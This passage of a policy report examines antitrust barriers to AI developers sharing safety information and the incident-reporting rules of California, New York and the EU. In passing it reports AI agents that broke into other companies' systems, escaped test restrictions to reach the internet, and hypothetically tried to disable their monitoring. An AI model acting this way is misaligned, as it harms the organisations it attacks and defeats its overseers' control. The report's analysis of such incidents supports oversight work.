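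OpenAI has already made such a promise in its charter, which commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before it does. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But a rival would presumably have to consent to its help, and Felstead thinks the arrangement might then count as an agreement to limit output.

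### The withdrawn guidelines

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on how they would judge cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" in which companies could normally assume their cooperation was lawful. One zone covered groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could take its place.

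The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the agencies asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them and accepted comments until May. They had issued no replacement when the article appeared. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

The leading AI developers lost less than this suggests. The Forum's members almost certainly have far more than 20 percent of the market for advanced models between them. It is also hard to name three independent research efforts that could replace theirs, because most of the obvious candidates already belong to the Forum. Felstead, too, thinks these limits would probably not have helped frontier developers.

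The guidelines defined safety zones, but they also explained that the agencies would apply the rule of reason when companies combined their work in a useful way and an agreement was reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits. A lawyer could once show that passage to a nervous executive, but now has to rely on court decisions about other industries.

### Felstead's proposals

Felstead's first proposal is to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already protects joint research. Courts judge companies that cooperate under this law by the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. If the companies also notify the government, they can limit any damages to the actual loss. For example, if customers proved that a joint project cost them $20 million, the companies would normally owe $60 million, but would owe only $20 million if they had notified the government.

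The Act probably already covers joint work on safety tests, as long as the companies have a contract. It does not cover agreements to limit output, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger. The companies would have to agree on these pauses through an open process, with a time limit and a way for others to review the decision. This exception would be harder to write than the rest of the Act, because leading companies could call a pause just as a competitor was catching up, and their evidence of danger might be too sensitive to publish.

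He also likes the idea of an exemption for sharing information about AI risks. It would be modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allowed companies to exchange signs of an attack and ways to stop it without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanges meant to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. Under its draft, the agencies could still ask a court to stop conduct that harmed competition.

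According to Claims Journal, a similar proposal in Congress from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. A person familiar with the matter said the bill had become part of the annual defence bill, but in September it had little chance of passing before the end of the year. The proposal would cover a warning like the one about Irregular's network as well as the exchange about copying. As reported, it would not let companies agree to delay a release.

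The agencies could act without Congress by writing new guidelines that include a protected zone for AI safety research, or by issuing a shorter statement like the one they published on cybersecurity in 2014. A group of developers could also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department can say that it doesn't currently intend to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to answer. Felstead suspects that developers haven't asked because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried than before.

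None of these steps by the agencies would fully protect a company. A new administration could reverse them, and private plaintiffs could sue regardless of what the agencies had written. An exemption passed by Congress would be safer, which is a good reason to prefer one despite the delay. But for ordinary exchanges of test results and incidents, the legal risk already seems low enough that a company could start without an exemption.

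### Do developers need a waiver?

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. He wanted leading developers to coordinate on common safety standards, and he asked for legal protection. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that he wrote that the government need not take part but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

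OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed three days later, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to coordinate on safety. Sam Altman, its chief executive, welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

OpenAI is probably right about exchanging test results and warnings, and Amodei is right to be careful about anything that resembles a joint slowdown. But the same people may discuss both. If safety researchers from three companies meet on Monday to compare failed tests, and their chief executives call for slower development on Tuesday, a plaintiff could argue that the companies agreed to slow down at Monday's meeting. A waiver covering the researchers' conversation would make that harder to argue.

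The government has shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He said this could look like "moat digging", or trying to keep competitors out. His complaint about the withdrawn guidelines suggests he may be more willing to explain the existing law than to exempt anyone from it.

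### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which many reports still call xAI. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

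*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when the essay appeared and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. The plaintiffs say the coordination began to take shape earlier, and cite a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July. The employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

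The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety reasons. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object only to competitors deciding together to slow down. Felstead draws much the same distinction between a voluntary pause, a legal requirement and a pausing agreement.

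The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement. Executives who praise a competitor's essay have not obviously promised one another anything, and Felstead notes that courts don't treat unspoken coordination between rivals as a violation of section 1. The plaintiffs would also have to show what their subscriptions would have been worth if development had gone faster, which is hard to calculate, especially if a faster release would also have had more dangerous faults.

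Even a weak case could discourage companies from sharing safety information. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers can ask for records of meetings between the companies, including meetings about incidents. A researcher who took notes on what a competitor told her about a failed test might have to hand over those notes. Her company's lawyers may prefer that she skip the meeting, even though the lawsuit is about slowing development, not exchanging warnings.

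### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It grew out of Hassabis's proposal in July for an American body to test the most powerful models before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

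The companies first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they had decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the earlier plan stalled because a draft executive order had too little support inside the Trump administration. Both accounts describe a plan and rely on unnamed sources, so any claim that the authority is already operating needs confirmation from one of the companies.

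The authority Stan describes would set standards for testing models before release, make rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The reporting rules would go further than the Forum's agreement, under which each member chooses what to share. But if the reports went only to the authority's staff and other members, outsiders would learn no more than they do from the Forum.

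The proposed AI authority is modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA works under a federal regulator, and most brokerage firms have to belong to FINRA, so a firm it expels can lose its business. A developer that left the AI authority could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or the government insisted on membership. The companies have not explained what powers the authority would have to enforce its rules.

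The plan comes from three of the Forum's six members. Smaller companies already had doubts about the leading developers' intentions. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies and would gain from weaker rules for small developers, but it is reasonable to ask the same questions about the authority.

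Even neutral rules can favour large companies. Suppose a certified audit costs $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on the audit, while one with $50 million would spend 10 percent. The smaller company might have to release fewer models or sell itself to a larger one. Charging each company in proportion to its revenue would remove most of this difference, if the largest companies agreed to pay more.

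Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't watch how they use it or take it back, however much it spends. It would not have the information to comply with a rule that required companies to report every serious incident within a few days. If the authority refused to certify any model that its developer could not switch off, it would exclude open-weight models altogether. Safety may justify that refusal when a model is dangerous enough, but companies that sell access to closed models should not be the only ones to decide.

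Katz and Shapiro's warning about agreements among some of an industry's firms applies here, since those firms have no reason to consider losses to firms outside the agreement. Antitrust law offers outsiders some protection, because they could sue if the authority used its standards to keep them out of the market. Under the 1993 research law, however, courts apply the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards. A court would therefore probably weigh the safety benefits, which would give the authority a defence.

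Whether the authority would shut anyone out depends on how much customers value its certificate. If few customers care, small developers can ignore it, but the authority will also do little to make the largest developers safer. If governments and banks refuse to buy uncertified models, the authority will strongly influence both safety and who can compete. In that case, seats for small developers and outside researchers would matter far more, and the founders could add them more easily before the launch than after.

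### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, including to make sure they don't hack other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and both the team and the auditor report to an independent committee of the company's board.

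The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. As reported, this is the only part of the accord that brings the companies together, and the rest concerns what happens inside each one. An auditor that finds a dangerous fault has to tell the board of the company that hired it, but the accord does not require the auditor to warn other developers that may have the same fault.

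Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits without having met the same standard. If the Standards Authority goes ahead, it could address this by certifying the auditors, though not every signatory is involved in planning it.

| Company | Member of the Forum | Planning the Standards Authority | Signed the accord | Subscribers are suing it |
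|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| SpaceXAI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |

The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. SpaceXAI did sign, which commits it to regular safety meetings with companies whose warnings within the Forum it can't see.

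Amodei had asked the government to mediate between developers "or at least enable" them to talk. The accord gives them a public reason to meet, and the administration would look foolish if it sued them just for meeting. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and the Sherman Act still applies even though a president signed the accord. Subscribers could still sue over what the companies agreed at a meeting, so lawyers will probably want to keep release dates off the agenda.

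## Reporting laws and public incident databases

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. These laws should remove the disadvantage of reporting first, because a developer that reports a failure knows its rivals must report theirs too.

Suppose ten developers have each had one incident. Each report is worth 1 to every developer that reads it, including the one that wrote it. A developer that reports loses 2, mostly through legal exposure. If it is the only one to report, it loses another 6 because it looks careless next to the other nine, but it avoids this second loss if all ten report.

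| | Developer reports | Developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else reports | 1 − 2 − 6 = −7 | 0 |
| Everyone else reports | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 |

Without a law, each developer is better off not reporting, whatever the others do. A law adds an expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. An expected penalty of slightly more than 1 is enough to make a developer report if it believes the other nine will obey, but the expected penalty must exceed 7 if it believes they will all ignore the law. A modest fine may therefore be too small to get developers to start reporting, even if it can keep them reporting afterward.

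The example also assumes that developers can read one another's reports. Suppose the reports instead go to a government office that keeps them secret, and this halves each developer's loss from reporting, from 2 to 1. No developer looks careless any more, but none learns anything from the others, so each ends up with 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 8. The government might still use the reports to protect the public.

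### Which incidents developers must report

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four types of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
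2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

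These thresholds are very high. If thieves copied a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under the first type. Only the fourth type resembles a near miss, because it doesn't require harm to anyone.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four types. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

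The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted by Mishcon de Reya). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises what counts as serious: a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A death counts even if the model contributed to it only indirectly.

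The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reporting the incidents that the Act says must be reported "without undue delay". According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

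The Code is voluntary, but companies that did not sign it must still obey the Act. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American companies that signed it, and says xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
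| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
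| Can the public request the report? | No | No | The Act requires authorities to protect confidential information |
| Must other developers receive it? | No | No | No |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell whichever authority can deal with the danger.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. If it does, both states could let developers follow the federal rules instead, as long as those rules are at least as strict. New York would still ask for a copy of each report. The bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would make it safer for developers to share information, but would not require them to.

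Chinese rules require companies to remove illegal AI-generated content and report it to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. These rules are mainly about controlling information and were not written for accidents with advanced models.

### Fines and the chance of getting caught

California's fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

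If a large developer thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught hiding an incident in California, its expected fine is at most $250,000. If its lawyers fear that a report would help a customer win $5 million in court, the fine alone gives it little reason to report. In the EU, a developer with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million, so the same chance of being caught would make the expected fine as high as €150 million. Companies also obey laws to avoid scandal or because their managers think they should.

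Whistleblower protections can also raise the chance that a developer is caught concealing an incident. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees in certain safety roles who tell the state's attorney general that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Several people would know about most concealed incidents, so protecting employees who report them may discourage concealment more than a larger fine would.

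Fines can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed. Google learned only in late July that its model had broken into three companies' systems in May. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, and the Code's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Code also commits developers to tracking serious incidents, including by checking news reports, social media and incident databases, but a duty to read test logs would have been more useful in Google's case.

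### Would Google have had to report?

Google's break-ins are a good test of these laws because the company said nothing publicly about them until 18 September, at least seven weeks after it found out.

California's law almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody is known to have been injured, there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, and no account of the incidents suggests the model deceived Google to get around its controls. New York's law was not yet in force, and its definitions would have led to the same result.

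The EU rules are less clear. The Code's five-day deadline explicitly covers cyberattacks. If Google learned of the break-ins by 31 July, it would have had to report them by 5 August, more than six weeks before the public heard. The European Commission could also enforce the rules by then, because its powers to demand information and recall models began on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

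But Google could argue that these were not serious incidents. Its model stopped by itself each time, and the Act's definition requires serious harm. The Code refers to a "serious cybersecurity breach" without saying how serious it must be. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* notes that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives developers some leeway. The duty to report may also depend on whether the three companies were in Europe and whether the model was already on sale there.

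OpenAI's agents did more at Hugging Face, but even that attack might not qualify in California. It would have to fall under the fourth type, and it is debatable whether agents that got around their restrictions had "deceived" OpenAI. If it did qualify, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell the state, 15 days after it realised on 20 July that it was responsible. The Code's five-day deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either deadline.

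OpenAI's earlier warnings would have been the most useful to share. In May, its staff saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but nobody yet knew of any harm. None of the three laws clearly required a report at that stage. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers have to mention a near miss only if it may be connected with a serious incident they are already reporting.

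The laws also don't cover Irregular, the contractor whose test network was connected to the internet by mistake. The reporting duties apply to companies that develop models, not to companies that test them. Irregular could have reported through the channel that California must keep open to the public, but it was not required to.

### Who learns from the reports

Staff at California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report they receive. They may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't require them to warn other developers. If a developer reported that a test contractor's machines were online by mistake, the contractor's other customers might never hear about it from the state.

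In aviation, NASA's analysts send an alert to whoever can fix a hazard. A state office could do the same for AI without naming the developer that reported the problem, but it would need staff who understand the reports. The Frontier Model Forum points out that requiring companies to report incidents does not give anyone the ability to respond to them. New York can pay for that ability because large developers must share the cost of running its new office.

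California's office must also produce a yearly summary for the governor and legislature, beginning on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. Neither state has yet had to disclose how many reports it has received, so it is too early to tell whether companies are complying. Even after the summaries appear, a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no incidents met the high thresholds or that developers did not report those that did.

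The summaries must combine incidents and remove names, which will be difficult when so few companies build frontier models. Suppose California receives two reports in a year, one about a model that tried to disable its monitoring and one about a stolen password. If the summary describes how each happened, engineers at other companies can probably guess which developers were involved, but a summary that gives only the number of incidents won't help anyone prevent another. NASA can publish detailed reports more safely because each one could have come from any of thousands of pilots.

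The laws make more information about test results public. When a large developer releases a new frontier model in California, it must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risks, the results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved. Because all large developers must do this, publishing a summary doesn't make any one of them look unusually risky.

But the developer can meet this requirement with a system card, and it can remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. It does not have to publish the model's answers to individual questions or use a common format, so the summaries may be no easier to compare than the LLaMA 65B scores were. The EU's Code calls for more detailed descriptions of tests, but developers only have to give them to the AI Office on request. The public gets a shortened version only where that is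 necessary to deal with a systemic risk.

### Databases built from news reports

Two public collections of AI incidents do not depend on developers. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, mostly links to news articles, and its editors group articles about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news and sort them by features such as severity, industry and type of harm.

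These databases have no first-mover problem, because they can include a company's failure without the company's participation, as long as someone else, such as a journalist or volunteer, reports it. Every Eval Ever similarly let outsiders enter published scores.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) put the number of reports in the AI Incident Database at more than 2,000. That number depends partly on what interests journalists, so it isn't a count of incidents. An event that attracts 50 articles can produce 50 reports, while one that happens quietly inside a company produces none.

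Kolt and colleagues criticise this database and similar projects for recording only tangible harm from AI systems already in use. They found that such databases omitted near misses and unexploited weaknesses, and contained relatively little about large-scale risks. The OECD does have a category for "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm, but its software can find a hazard only if the press has written about it.

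This problem comes more from the source than from the categories. A crash leaves a victim who may complain, whereas a near miss may appear only in the developer's logs. A database that relied on the press could not have recorded OpenAI's May and June warnings until the company published its report in late August.

Articles also rarely include the details an engineer at another company would need. They might report that an agent escaped from a test but leave out its instructions, its tools and the safeguard that failed. A public database is therefore better for showing which kinds of harm have occurred than for explaining how to prevent them.

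Public incident databases can help regulators find unreported incidents. If an article describes a serious accident that the developer has not reported, the regulator can ask why. The Code commits its signatories to checking incident databases, so a signatory would also find it hard to argue that it had overlooked an entry about its own model. But confidential reports to regulators do not become entries in the public databases.

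### The risk of minimal reports

A company that has to report an incident might disclose as little as possible. California's form covers only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether the developer was using the model internally, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could complete it without explaining the cause.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that if companies have to file before they have finished investigating, they either send unreliable reports or face unreasonable work. New York seems to have the greatest risk of this, because it gives developers 72 hours to report and lets them add information later but does not require it.

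The EU's Code handles this better by requiring reports in stages, so that regulators learn of the danger quickly and get an explanation later. The first report needs only the basic facts as far as the developer knows them, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer must send a final report that analyzes the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

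The Forum also wants precise definitions, because vague ones lead companies to report different things and broad ones could hide serious incidents among trivial ones. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping the definitions narrow. NASA's staff pick out the urgent reports from the thousands they receive each month, and the handful of frontier developers would probably send far fewer. So far, the greater danger seems to be that the definitions exclude the most useful incidents.

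Companies would also write fuller reports if doing so were less likely to hurt them. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist or competitor can't get a copy just by asking. But the reporting rules don't stop a plaintiff from asking a court for the report, and they don't protect the company from penalties for what the report reveals. In California, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published safety plan, and an honest incident report might reveal such a failure.

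The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The firm says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. The statement may reassure a company that deals mainly with the Commission, but an injured customer's lawyer could still use the facts in the report.

California could offer developers something like the waiver that pilots get, by dropping the fine for an honest mistake that a developer reports fully and on time. But the maximum fine is $1 million, so the waiver would be worth little to a company more worried about lawsuits. California would probably do more good by keeping the report out of court while still allowing the company's own records as evidence, as lawmakers might do for shared crash recordings. Victims would lose little evidence, and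 the company could write a candid explanation without handing it to the victims' lawyers.

Kolt and colleagues propose a system for sharing reports more widely. Developers would give commercially sensitive details, such as how they train their models, only to governments. They would share information about incidents, near misses and safeguards with governments, independent experts and, as in the members-only repository, other developers that contribute. Three of the ten researchers worked on the paper while at Google DeepMind, so the idea has had some support inside a leading developer.

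The researchers admit it is hard to separate safety information from commercial secrets. An office could start with incidents where this is less of a problem, such as faulty test networks, stolen passwords and weaknesses in software that several developers use. A law could require developers to report these incidents even when nobody was hurt, and require the office to warn other developers.
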